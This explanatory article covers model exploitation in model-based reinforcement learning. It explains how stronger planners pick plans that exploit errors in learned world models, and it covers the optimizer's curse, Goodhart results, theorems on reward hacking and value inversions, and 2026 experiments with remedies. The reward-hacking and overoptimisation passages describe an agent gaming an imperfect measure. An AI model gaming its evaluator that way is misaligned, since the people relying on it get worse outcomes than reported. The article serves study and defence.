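# Will stronger planners exploit the flaws in their own learned world models?

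## What is a learned world model, and how can a planner exploit it?

A learned world model is a program, usually a neural network, that predicts what happens next, given the current situation and an action. Engineers train it on records of what an agent's sensors showed, what the agent did, and what the sensors showed afterwards. An agent can use the model to predict the results of actions before taking them, so it needs less real-world trial and error and, if it is a robot, is less likely to break something. A planner uses the model to search for the sequence of actions whose predicted outcome scores best.

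The planner judges plans only by the model's predictions, so if an error in the model makes a bad plan look good, the planner may choose that plan. Researchers call this model exploitation. A better planner could therefore do worse, because it is better at finding these errors.

### Basic terms

Suppose a robot is in a room with a ten-by-ten grid of floor squares. A thin wall with one door divides the room. The robot starts on the left of the wall, and its charger is on the right.

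Reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from reward, has standard terms for this. The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, which here is the square the robot stands on. (A real robot usually has to infer its state from observations such as camera images.) The *actions* are moving up, down, left and right. The *transition model* gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. Here, moving right takes the robot one square to the right unless a wall blocks it, in which case it stays where it is. The *reward* is a number the robot receives at each step, here 1 for the step that reaches the charger and 0 for every other step. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state.

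Later rewards usually count for less. The *discount factor* γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, multiplies a reward that arrives t steps from now by γᵗ. The *value* of a policy π is the discounted sum that it collects on average:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The discount factor also roughly determines how far ahead the agent looks. The usual measure is the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99. If the route through the door takes seven steps, it is worth 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, at γ = 0.9. Without the wall, a straight line to the charger would take three steps and be worth 0.9², or 0.81.

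All this assumes that the robot has the true transition model, which describes how floors and walls actually behave. In practice it has only an estimate fitted to data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, stresses that the estimate need not reproduce every detail, as long as it predicts what matters for decisions. Many current world models therefore predict compressed features of a camera image rather than its pixels. The robot also needs an evaluator to score the predicted outcomes. This can be a learned reward model, a network that estimates value, or the distance between the predicted features and those of a picture of the goal.

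### Two ways to use the model

In decision-time planning, an agent consults its model when it chooses an action. The robot simulates many routes from its starting square and drives off along the best one. Most such planners execute only the first part of the plan, observe the result and search again, which engineers call model predictive control.

The alternative is background planning, which uses the model beforehand to train a policy. The policy practices on thousands of simulated crossings and later drives without simulating anything. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) gives Dreamer, a family of agents that learn from imagined experience, as an example. It also explains that an agent planning at decision time can adapt immediately to a new goal and use extra computing power, but is exposed to the model's errors at every step. A policy trained on imagined experience is exposed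 to those errors during training and keeps the habits it learns from them.

Three search methods come up again and again in decision-time planning.

The cross-entropy method (CEM) draws a batch of action sequences at random, runs each one through the world model, ranks them by predicted cost, and keeps the best few. Then it shifts its sampling distribution towards those and draws again. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) studied a version that draws 300 sequences per round and keeps 30. After 30 rounds and 9,000 candidates, it returns the mean of the final distribution as its plan.

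Gradient planning treats the predicted cost as a smooth function of the actions. It works backwards through the neural network to calculate how a small change in each action would change the cost, adjusts all the actions in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. One planner in *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) makes 100 such adjustments per search to a plan five model steps long, executes one step, and starts the next search from the rest of the plan. Adversarial examples, which are images altered until a classifier mislabels them, can be made the same way by adjusting pixels instead of actions.

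Monte Carlo tree search suits choices between separate options, such as moves in a board game. It grows a tree of possible futures from the current state. Each simulation moves down the tree, favouring actions that have scored well or that earlier simulations have hardly tried. When it reaches the edge of the tree, it adds a new state, estimates that state's value, and passes the estimate back up the path. After all the simulations have run, the agent typically takes the action from the current state that they tried most often. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, runs this search on a learned model.

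In each case the search budget is a number that someone can turn up: more candidates, more rounds or more simulations.

### Through the wall

Now the robot has a learned model with one flaw. In the training records, the robot drove all over the open floor and through the door, and it bumped into nearly every stretch of the wall, but never the stretch directly between its starting square and the charger. There, the model extrapolates from what usually happens when the robot moves right, and predicts that the robot will end up one square further right, on the other side of the wall.

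CEM first draws 300 random sequences. About five of them will begin with three moves to the right (the chance is one in 64). The model predicts that these five reach the charger in three steps, and the evaluator scores them at 0.81, above anything else in the batch. The valid route needs seven correct moves in a row, so it is much rarer in a random batch, and it would score only 0.53. CEM keeps the top 30 sequences and shifts its distribution towards moving right. Each new batch contains more sequences that go through the wall, until all of them do. When the robot executes the resulting plan, it hits the wall.

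The plan's predicted value was 0.81, but its real value is 0. This difference is the plan's optimism. A plan that the model predicts will succeed but that fails when executed is an adversarial plan. Very little model error is enough to produce one. With 100 squares and four moves, the model makes 400 predictions, and only one was wrong, so the model is 99.75% accurate by the usual measure.

The three steps and seven steps come from a maze in *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026), where an imagined route reaches its goal early by passing through a wall. Tian and colleagues found a similar failure when they planned with DINO-WM, a published world model, in a simulated pair of rooms joined by a door. In one of their examples, CEM's plan after 10 rounds reached the goal. After 30 rounds, CEM had replaced it with a plan that ended on the wrong side of the wall, although the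 model predicted that this plan would also reach the goal.

### Not the same as a random error, or a wrong goal

Any model makes mistakes. If a robot followed a fixed route chosen without the model, the model's errors would sometimes make that route look better than it is and sometimes worse. Search changes this balance because the planner picks the route that looks best under the model. If the model wrongly predicted that part of the open floor was blocked, the planner would go around it, and the robot would lose a step or two. But an error that makes a route look better than it is moves that route up the ranking, so the errors that remain in the final plan are mostly of this kind. Atkeson made this point in *Nonparametric Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* in 1997: "the planning process seeks out modeling error that reduces apparent cost."

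*How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020) separates exploitation from another common failure, the build-up of small errors over a long plan. For example, after a robot touches an object, the predicted and real paths can drift apart quickly even though each prediction was nearly right. This can happen to any long prediction, whether or not a search selected it. In practice the two failures occur together, and it isn't always easy to tell which one spoiled a given plan. Bhamidipaty and colleagues list a robotaxi that kept driving with a pedestrian trapped underneath it among the consequences of model exploitation. That case seems more like a gap in the model, since nothing in their account suggests that the planner chose to drive on because the error made driving on look good.

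Model exploitation is also different from having a wrong goal. The robot at the wall had the right goal, which was to reach the charger, and its plan failed by that standard. If the designers had rewarded it for distance covered, it might have driven in circles all day and collected a great deal of reward without benefiting anyone. Executing the plan usually shows which problem occurred, because model exploitation leads to less reward than the model predicted, while a wrong goal leads to good reward for behavior the designers didn't want.

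Confusing the world model with the evaluator can do harm. Bhamidipaty and colleagues consider a person who compares two imagined trips, one through the door and one through the wall. If asked which trip does the task better, the person may well pick the shorter one, through the wall, and training on that answer reinforces the model's error. The same person picks the door when asked which trip is physically realistic. The distinction blurs when the evaluator is itself a learned network, because a planner can exploit its errors too.

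### Where the idea comes from

The worry predates deep learning. In the 1990s, control engineers were already fitting models to data and computing the best controller as though the fitted model were exact. In *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning* (1996), Schneider warned that this could be disastrous. He tested it on a simulated cart that had to reach a target quickly while balancing a pole. A controller computed from a model fitted to 50 data points succeeded from 12 units away but crashed from farther out, because the path that looked best in the model ran far outside the data. A more cautious controller, which accounted for the model's uncertainty, reached the target from 17 units away without dropping the pole.

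Atkeson's remark came from work with a real robot arm that learned to swing up a pendulum. To remedy the problem, he let the planner depart from the model at a penalty. With no penalty, the learned model had no influence and learning failed. Planning also failed when the penalty was very high, because the plan had to follow the model closely.

By 2011 the common term was "model bias". *PILCO* (Deisenroth and Rasmussen, 2011) used it for the built-in assumption that a learned model resembles reality closely enough. With little data, many models fit equally well, and whichever one the algorithm picks will make more or less arbitrary predictions away from the data, with complete confidence. This account describes a flaw in the model but does not address the search.

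Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, studied how far ahead a planner should look when its model is inaccurate. They generated random decision problems with ten states and two actions, estimated the transitions from a handful of trajectories, and planned with different discount factors. Although the true discount factor was 0.99, planning with a smaller one, which shortens the horizon, could give better results in the true problem. The best discount factor rose with the amount of data. They explained this as overfitting. A longer horizon gives the planner more policies to choose from, so when the model is inaccurate, the policy that scores best in it is more likely to be one that happens to suit its errors. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, named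 the effect "planner overfitting". They got a similar benefit from a different constraint, making the planner assume that some of its actions would be random.

The current name, "model exploitation", followed soon after. In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent inside a learned copy of the video game Doom, and it found a way of moving that stopped the monsters in the copy from shooting. They headed that part of their paper "Cheating the World Model". *When to Trust Your Model* (2019) used the phrase "model exploitation". *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) credits these two works with establishing the term, and defines it formally in terms of policies that rank in opposite order in the model and in reality. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* instead uses the term neutrally, to mean making use of a model.

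### The argument in steps

Put together, the case for expecting more trouble from stronger planners runs like this:

1. Every learned world model has errors.
2. Some of those errors make bad plans look good.
3. A stronger search finds more of those errors.
4. As agents become more capable, their world models will not improve fast enough to make up for the stronger search.
5. So future agents that plan with learned models are at risk of choosing plans that fail, and safety checks that rely on such models, including formal verifiers, are at risk of approving them.

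The following sections test each premise in turn. Hardly anyone who works with learned models would dispute premise 1, and the robot at the wall shows that premise 2 can hold. People disagree about premises 3 and 4. Ibarz and colleagues, writing from experience with physical robots, call model exploitation a real challenge but say they have several tools against it in practice: they train on broad data, collect more wherever the model has failed, estimate the model's uncertainty, and replan often. If tools like these keep working as search budgets grow, premise 4 is false and the conclusion does not follow.

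## Why would a longer search find more of a model's errors?

Longer searches find more overrated plans as well as better ones, so premise 3 is easy to believe. But the agent does worse only if it picks overrated plans over good ones, and basic probability theory can show when that happens.

### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies people who estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the chosen option will tend to turn out worse than its estimate, because choosing the highest estimate favours options whose estimates happened to be too high.

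*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that the average disappointment, meaning the chosen option's estimate minus its true value, can't be negative. The chosen option has an estimate at least as high as the truly best option's, and a true value no higher. Its estimate therefore exceeds its true value by at least as much as the best option's does, and the best option's excess is zero on average.

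The average disappointment grows slowly with the number of options. If the options are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, it is 0.85 standard deviations of the error for three options, 1.54 for ten and 3.24 for 1,000. *Distribution of the maximum of random variables* (Grossmann, 2022) calculates the last figure as the average highest value among 1,000 standard normal draws.

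These figures are for equally good options, where the disappointment is largest but it doesn't matter which one is chosen. When the options differ, the decision maker picks the best one more often. In a correction to their original figures, Smith and Winkler (2007) considered three options whose true values are spaced one standard deviation of the error apart. The decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54. With a spacing of two standard deviations, the figures are 92% and 0.21.

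### The gap grows and the plan improves

The plans a planner chooses among usually differ in value. Suppose their true values V follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the model predicts V + X for each plan, where X is an independent error with the same distribution. The planner has only the sum for each plan, not V or X separately, and it picks the plan with the highest sum.

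The sum has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, so the highest of ten sums averages 1.54 × 1.41, or about 2.18. Value and error have the same distribution, so each contributes half of that on average. The chosen plan therefore has an average true value of about 1.09, and the model's estimate is too high by the same amount on average.

With 1,000 candidates, the same calculation gives a true value of 2.29 and an optimism of 2.29, so both have roughly doubled. An agent with this model should search for as long as it can. This holds even if the model's errors are three times as large. The optimism then rises from 4.4 at ten candidates to 9.2 at 1,000, but the true value also rises, from 0.49 to 1.03.

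With a perfect model, the agent would choose the best of 1,000 plans, worth 3.24, so it loses 0.95 by relying on predictions with errors as large as the differences between plans. The agent's results still improve with extra search, even as the gap between predicted and actual results widens. Someone who looked only at that gap might conclude that the extra search was doing harm.

Smith and Winkler proposed correcting for the disappointment by combining each estimate with a prior belief about how good such options usually are. In the example above, this halves every prediction. The predictions are then right on average, but their ranking stays the same, so the planner picks the same plan. The choice changes only if some predictions are known to be less reliable than others and the planner discounts those more heavily. The difficulty, as Ben-Haim points out, is that someone has to supply the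 probabilities.

Real planners differ from the example in two ways, which have opposite effects. First, candidate plans often share steps, so they share errors too, and an error that raises every prediction equally doesn't affect the choice. Smith and Winkler therefore expected positively correlated errors to reduce the disappointment. Second, CEM and gradient planning move towards plans with higher predictions, so 9,000 candidates from CEM can reach scores that a random sample of 9,000 would almost never contain.

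### When more search makes the result worse

Another model has one rare flaw instead of the everyday errors in the previous example. It predicts the values of 999 plans in every 1,000 perfectly. The remaining plan goes through something like the unexplored stretch of wall. Its predicted value is 10, but its true value is 0, the same as an average plan's. The table compares the two models.

| Plans compared | Everyday errors: true value of the chosen plan | Everyday errors: optimism | Rare flaw: true value of the chosen plan | Rare flaw: optimism |
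|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.52 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.27 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 1.19 | 6.32 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 0.00 | 10.00 |

With ten or 100 candidates, the model with the rare flaw is clearly better, because the search rarely finds a flawed plan. With 1,000 candidates, there is a 63% chance that at least one is flawed, and the agent always picks a flawed plan over a sound one. By 10,000, the agent would do as well picking a plan at random. If flawed plans caused damage instead of achieving nothing, the agent would do worse than random. An engineer who tested both models with a small search would choose the wrong one for a large search.

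*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) works out a general condition for this kind of collapse. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop being useful once people aim for it. The paper models search as picking at random among all plans whose predicted value exceeds a threshold, and then raises the threshold.

The result depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. A normal distribution has a light tail. Fewer than one in 100 of its values above four standard deviations are also above five. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as a power law, the probability of exceeding a given size falls more slowly than any exponential curve as that size increases.

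The average true value of the selected plans rises without limit as the search gets longer if the errors are independent of the true values and have tails as light as a normal distribution's, and if there is no limit to how good a plan can be. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the true values have much lighter tails, the average true value of the selected plans instead falls back to the average of all plans. "Much lighter" here means, roughly, that the chance that a plan's true value exceeds t, divided by the chance that its error does, shrinks faster than 1/t.

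*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) explains the difference by considering how a plan is most likely to get a very high score, where the score is the sum of the plan's true value and the model's error. With light tails, an extreme value of either is so rare that a very high score most likely comes from a fairly good plan with a fairly large error. With heavy tails, it is more likely to come from a single huge error than from moderately large contributions by both. In one of the essay's examples, a little selection improves the true value, but stronger selection undoes the improvement.

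Most real tasks have a best possible plan, which limits how high true values can rise. For the robot, that plan is the quickest route through the door, worth 0.53. With light-tailed, independent errors, the true result levels off near that limit while the optimism keeps growing. Model errors are usually limited too, so strictly speaking they have no heavy tail. But as the rare flaw shows, a limited error can ruin a search if it is large compared with the differences between good plans.

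Independence is the more doubtful assumption. Even an extreme search does no worse than picking a plan at random if errors are independent of true values, but it can do worse if they are not. Kwa and colleagues construct a case where the errors average zero at every true value and have light tails, yet the search still fails to find the best plans. The model predicts very good and very bad plans exactly, but its errors for plans within one standard deviation of the average have a standard deviation of 2. A prediction of 8 is far more likely to come from a mediocre plan with a large error than from a plan that is really worth 8. However long the search, it will nearly always return a plan worth less than 1, even when the candidates include plans worth 3 or 4 that the model rates correctly.

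A learned world model is likely to have errors of this dependent kind. It is most accurate near its training data, and plans that look unusually good often leave that region, as the best-looking path did in Schneider's cart-and-pole experiment. A reviewer whose comments are appended to *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* thinks independent noise is a poor description of the errors in measures generally. Smiles, for example, normally indicate happy people, but they would indicate very little in a world with more lifelike dummies than people.

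Some evidence suggests that dependence between errors and quality matters more in practice than heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, networks that score the output of language models, and found mostly light-tailed scores. Yet earlier experiments had found that optimising too hard against reward models lowers the true quality of the output. Kwa and colleagues think dependence explains this decline, though they allow that a stronger search might uncover heavy tails.

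A designer can try to keep the agent close to familiar behaviour, where the errors are smaller, usually by penalising the KL divergence, which measures how far the new policy's probabilities depart from the old ones. Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty can fail when the errors are heavy-tailed. A policy can act as before almost all the time and very occasionally pick something with an enormous error. Its average predicted value can then be as high as you like while the divergence stays close to zero. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend instead penalising the chi-squared divergence between the states and actions that the two policies visit. They proved a lower bound on how much the true reward improves when this penalty is large enough.

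### Policies in the wrong order

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (May 2026) is about ranking rather than optimism. Its definition takes a task and two policies, π and π′. The model is exploitable if some such pair satisfies both of these conditions:

J_real(π) > J_real(π′) and J_model(π′) > J_model(π)

The robot's model ranks the route through the wall (0.81) above the route through the door (0.53), although only the door leads to the charger. This ranking error is a value inversion. If the model overrated every route by as much as it overrates the route through the wall, the planner would still choose the door, because the door would still rank higher.

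The definition adapts one from Skalse, Howe and colleagues' *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). In reward hacking, an agent scores well on an imperfect reward function, called a proxy, but badly on the true one. They call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which matter equally to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom isn't hackable, even though it ignores the kitchen.

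Such harmless simplifications are rare. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the robot can choose its actions with any probabilities, a proxy avoids inversions only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two reward functions gives every policy the same value.

Their proof doesn't carry over to world models. A policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards, but it depends on the transition probabilities in a more complicated way, since each prediction feeds into the next. The two problems are still related, because *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows how to turn any inversion due to a wrong model into one due to a wrong reward function. The reverse isn't always possible. Suppose an agent earns a point each time it presses the left button, whatever state it is in, and must choose between always pressing left and always pressing right. A wrong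 reward function could reverse the ranking of these two policies, but no mistake about what happens after each press could do so.

### Why nearly every imperfect model has an inversion

The main theorem of *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies to problems with finitely many states and actions. It covers any set of policies that contains an open subset, meaning that the set includes some policy and every policy made by slightly changing its action probabilities. The set of all policies qualifies. On such a set, either the model's ranking of the policies matches their true ranking exactly or there is an inversion, unless every policy has the same value in reality or in the model.

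We can picture each policy as a point on a map with two sets of contour lines, one for real value and one for predicted value. The gradients of the two value functions give the directions in which real and predicted value rise fastest at each point. If those directions differ, some third direction raises one value and lowers the other. A small step in that direction and a small step in the opposite direction, both from the same starting point, lead to two policies whose predicted values are in the opposite order to their real values.

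The only way to avoid this is for both gradients to point in the same direction everywhere, in which case the two rankings are identical. The proof uses the fact that a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities. If the gradients of two such functions point in the same direction throughout even a tiny region, they do so everywhere.

A model that doesn't reproduce the true ranking must rank some pair of policies incorrectly, if only by predicting a tie where there is a real difference. The theorem adds only that these errors can't all involve ties, so it is less alarming than it first sounds.

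A planner also won't necessarily run into the inversion. If the two gradients are one degree apart, about one direction in 180 improves the policy by one measure and worsens it by the other. Those directions are almost at right angles to both gradients, so they change both values very little. A planner that follows the model's gradient takes a different direction, and a small enough step still improves the real result. A small step along the model's gradient does harm only where the gradients are more than 90 degrees apart.

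Skalse and colleagues acknowledged this and called their definition conservative. They asked whether optimising a proxy could make things worse, and assumed nothing about the path the optimiser takes. Laidlaw and colleagues consider the definition too restrictive, since almost no realistic proxy would pass. They instead require the proxy to correlate with the true reward under some ordinary "base" policy, and count optimising it as hacking only if this leads to less true reward than the base policy gets. A similar test for planning would be whether the agent does worse with the search than without it. By that test, the everyday errors described earlier would not count as hacking at any search budget. The rare flaw does not count at 1,000 candidates, but by 10,000 the search does no better than a random choice.

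### Would a shorter list of policies help?

The theorem also applies to the set of all policies within any given distance of the best one, however small, and to the set of all nearly deterministic policies. Limiting the policies to sensible ones in either way therefore does not rule out inversions.

Finite lists of policies are different because they contain no open subset. Skalse and colleagues proved that every finite list allows a proxy reward that differs meaningfully from the true reward without reversing the order of any two policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* supplies a small extra condition that this result needs. World models have no such guarantee, and the paper gives a counterexample with two states, two actions and three policies. The guarantee fails there because every possible world model ranks the three policies correctly, which leaves no model that ranks them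 differently. The example is therefore no evidence that planners that choose from finite lists are in danger. The paper leaves open which tasks and finite lists allow a harmless imperfect model.

Many planners compare a finite number of candidate policies, so this gap in the theory matters. Part of it is easy to fill. If the model's error for every candidate is less than half the smallest difference between their real values, the model ranks them all correctly. But a longer list usually contains policies that are closer in value, so the model has to be more accurate to rank them correctly. The new mistakes may be harmless, since choosing the worse of two nearly equal policies loses little value.

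Arumugam and colleagues proved a bound that shows what is at stake when a planner considers more policies. The planner's loss, compared with the best policy of all, is at most

(the shortfall of the best policy on the list) + 2 × (the largest error in the model's value for any policy on the list)

Adding policies to the list can only reduce the shortfall and can only increase the largest error, so a longer list can help or hurt, depending on which changes faster.

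### How far ahead is it safe to plan?

Since exact agreement is too much to ask, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also considers what happens if a designer tolerates inversions up to some size e. An inversion counts only if reality favours one policy by more than e and the model favours the other by more than e. The rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. The model's error d is the largest share of probability that it misplaces when predicting the next state, taking the worst combination of state and action. No inversion larger than e can then occur if the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

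H = ((1 + e) + √((1 − e)² + 4e/d)) / 2

This is the safe horizon, which simplifies to 1 + 1/√d when e = 1. An error of 0.01 gives a safe horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.0001 gives 101. So planning about ten times as far ahead requires a model with a hundredth of the error.

A longer horizon gives the model more steps at which to make a mistake, and it increases the amount of later reward that each mistake can affect. The worst possible inversion therefore grows roughly with the square of the horizon.

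The requirement is so steep partly because the tolerance stays at 1 while the total reward grows. An agent can collect at most 11 over an effective horizon of 11 steps, and at most 101 over 101 steps. If the designer tolerates an inversion worth one eleventh of the maximum in both cases, the error only has to fall from 0.01 to 0.001, a tenfold reduction for a roughly tenfold longer horizon.

The formula uses the model's worst error anywhere, even in states that the agent never visits. The robot's model is completely wrong about one transition, so d = 1 and the safe horizon is 1 + e. With a tolerance of 0.2, that is 1.2 steps, which hardly lets the robot plan beyond its next move. This caution is justified here, because the model has an inversion of about 0.28 at the robot's effective horizon of ten steps. But the formula would give the same safe horizon if the faulty transition were in a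 corner that no sensible route goes near.

This way of measuring error also doesn't account for how far off a prediction is. A model that puts the robot on a neighbouring square counts as just as wrong as one that puts it on the far side of the room. In a world with continuous positions, a definite prediction that was off by a millimetre would count as completely wrong, so the formula couldn't be used there unchanged. The theorems cover only finite problems in which the agent can see the full state, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* leaves continuous and partly hidden worlds for later work.

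Within those limits, nobody can improve the safe horizon without further assumptions, because some problems reach it exactly. In one of them, one action keeps the agent in a rewarding state, the other risks moving it permanently to a worthless one, and the model has the two actions swapped. Most problems don't reach this worst case. The paper compares the worst possible inversion with the actual one for some small examples at γ = 0.9, where a policy can earn at most 10. A model with an error of 0.81 had an inversion of 0.66 out of a possible 8.79. Another, with a smaller error of 0.64, had an inversion of 4.35 out of a possible 8.52. A third, with an error of 0.14, had no inversion among the policies tested. The size of a model's worst error is therefore a poor guide to how badly it will mislead a planner.

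Arumugam and colleagues found a similar mismatch in random problems like those Jiang and colleagues used. With fewer than 50,000 samples of each state-action pair, a worst-case bound was lowest for an agent that didn't look ahead at all. But agents with far less data than that did best when they planned some way ahead.

Neither the safe horizon nor the exploitability theorem depends on the search budget. A planner that compares ten plans has the same safe horizon as one that compares ten million, if both use the same model for the same task. Researchers therefore can't use the theory of inversions to predict whether a particular agent will do worse as it searches longer. That depends on where the model's errors lie and how large they are compared with the differences between good plans. Researchers can find this out only by running planners on trained models with increasing search budgets.

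## Does more planning lead to worse results in current world models?

Sometimes it does. In the clearest case, a planner's success rate on a simple navigation task fell by half as it searched longer. In most other tests from autumn 2026, more search improved the results or made little difference.

Researchers had known for years that planners overestimate their reward when they use learned models. *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues, 2021) compared planning with learned models to planning with the simulator that those models imitated. The planner often overestimated the reward it would collect when it used learned models, but rarely when it used the simulator. Some of the plans made with learned models were physically impossible, such as a humanoid floating in mid-air or a ball passing through the bottom of a cup. But real results can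 improve even as the overestimate grows, so testing whether extra search does harm requires stopping the same search at different points and executing each plan.

### Longer searches on the Wall task

Tian and colleagues did this in November 2026. They mainly tested on Wall, the simulated pair of rooms joined by a door, using 148 combinations of start and goal. The world model was DINO-WM, which uses a pretrained image network to turn camera images into features and predicts the features after each block of five actions. Each plan has five blocks, and the planner scores it essentially by the distance between the predicted final features and the goal's features.

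They ran CEM with 300 candidates per round. After each round, they executed the current plan in the simulator from the original starting position. The success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted cost kept falling throughout.

They also executed 50 candidates from single rounds to compare their predicted and true costs. At round 10, on average, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. By round 20, only 44% did, so CEM was selecting candidates mostly on model error.

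The declines on two other tasks were much smaller. These tests used LeWM, a lightweight world model that learns its own image features, with 200 problems per task. On Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, success fell from 68% to 64%. On TwoRoom, another navigation task, it fell from 80% to 77%. Drops of this size could be due to chance, especially because each peak is the best of 30 measurements.

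### How often do planners lose a good plan?

Tian and colleagues define a planner's adversarial rate as the fraction of problems its final plan fails, among those its plan solved after at least one round. On Wall, CEM solved 122 problems at some point but failed 64 of them in the end, a rate of 52%. In all 61 cases where they could compare the earlier successful plan with the final one, CEM had dropped the successful plan because the model predicted a lower cost for the failing one.

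They measured the rate for 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. Some used JEPA-WM, a relative of DINO-WM, and some used a planner called MPPI (model predictive path integral control). Like CEM, MPPI samples action sequences and averages them, but it weights them by predicted cost.

| Task | Planner and world model | Adversarial rate | Problems lost, out of those solved at some point |
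|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | MPPI with DINO-WM | 68% | 75 of 111 |
| Wall | CEM with DINO-WM | 52% | 64 of 122 |
| Wall | MPPI with JEPA-WM | 32% | 35 of 110 |
| Wall | CEM with JEPA-WM | 14% | 15 of 104 |
| Reacher | CEM with LeWM | 47% | 64 of 137 |
| Cube | MPPI with LeWM | 17% | 25 of 151 |
| Cube | CEM with LeWM | 16% | 25 of 152 |
| Push-T | CEM with LeWM | 8% | 15 of 178 |
| Push-T | CEM with JEPA-WM | 6% | 3 of 48 |
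| Push-T | CEM with DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 46 |
| TwoRoom | CEM with LeWM | 7% | 12 of 165 |
| TwoRoom | MPPI with LeWM | 7% | 13 of 185 |
| PointMaze | CEM with DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 50 |

Seven combinations have rates from 14% to 68%, and the other six have rates of 8% or less. The seven higher rates all come from Wall, Cube and Reacher (moving a jointed arm to a target), and the six lower rates all come from Push-T (pushing a T-shaped block into place), TwoRoom and PointMaze. Both groups include all three world models and both planners.

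The rate overstates what an agent would gain by stopping earlier, because it includes the problems lost but not the ones gained. On Cube, CEM solved 152 problems at some point, but never more than about 136 at the same point. By the end it had lost 25 of the 152, but its success rate was only four percentage points below its peak.

### What was wrong with the Wall model

The worst results came from a mismatch in the Wall training data, where an action of size one moves the agent two units in the pictures but only one unit in the stored positions. DINO-WM learned from both, so it underestimated by half how far an action changes the agent's position, and the planner exploited this by choosing actions that were too large. The usual test of prediction accuracy did not reveal the problem.

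Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, which raised success from 39% to 82% and cut the adversarial rate from 52% to 5%. Extra training alone did not explain the improvement, because on 50 problems the same fine-tuning reached 42% success with the original labels and 84% with corrected ones.

The steepest decline measured in these models came largely from a fixable mistake in a dataset, so a carefully built model might do far better. But the mistake was in published data, and the normal checks had missed it. It also does not explain the 47% on Reacher or the losses on Cube, which Tian and colleagues did not trace to a particular fault.

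The bad plans on Wall used oversized actions, but forbidding actions outside the range in the training data raised success only to 52%. On Cube it didn't help. Hardly any actions there were out of range, and the failing plans combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model predicted wrongly.

### Could the model flag its own bad plans?

Tian and colleagues tested several warning scores on problems that CEM had already solved once. They measured each score's AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen failing plan a stronger warning than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

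The predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The distance between the predicted final state and the nearest training example did no better, at 0.47 and 0.46. Several more complex tests for unfamiliar states reached at most 0.56 on Wall and 0.63 on Cube.

These scores fail because CEM has already selected for a predicted future that ends at the goal. The model therefore predicts that both good and bad plans will end in an ordinary scene with the agent in the right place. Scores based on the planned actions did slightly better on Wall, at 0.61 and 0.63, because the actions there were too large, but they reached at most 0.56 on Cube.

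### The round-trip check

The remedy that Tian and colleagues propose compares a plan's actions with the movement that the model predicts from them. It works like this:

1. Before any planning, engineers train a small network on the recorded data. Given two encoded images five actions apart, it estimates the sum of those five actions.
2. During the search, the world model predicts a series of states for each candidate plan, as usual.
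3. The small network takes each pair of consecutive predicted states and estimates the sum of the actions between them.
4. The planner subtracts the sum of the actions actually in the plan, squares the difference, and averages the result over all the blocks. Call this mismatch r.
5. CEM then ranks the candidates by a new cost, in which ĉ is the predicted cost and σ is the standard deviation over the candidates in that round:

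ĉ + β × (σ(ĉ)/σ(r)) × r

The ratio puts the two quantities on the same scale, so β alone determines how much the mismatch counts. The network estimates a sum because many sets of five actions lead from one state to the same next state. On TwoRoom, the network explained 96% of the variation in the sums, whereas a network that estimated the individual actions did no better than guessing their average.

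With the check, CEM's success rate after 30 rounds rose from 39% to 76% on Wall, from 64% to 79% on Cube, and from 77% to 81% on TwoRoom. The success rate of MPPI with JEPA-WM rose from 56% to 94% on Wall. For CEM on Wall and Cube, the check added at most 3.1% to planning time.

Other remedies were less effective on Wall. Stopping at the best round gave 56%. Penalising plans on which five versions of the predictor disagreed gave 61%. This penalty probably helped less because the five versions had learned the same mistake from the same labels. Lutter and colleagues had also found that averaging over several models improves planning but does not prevent exploitation.

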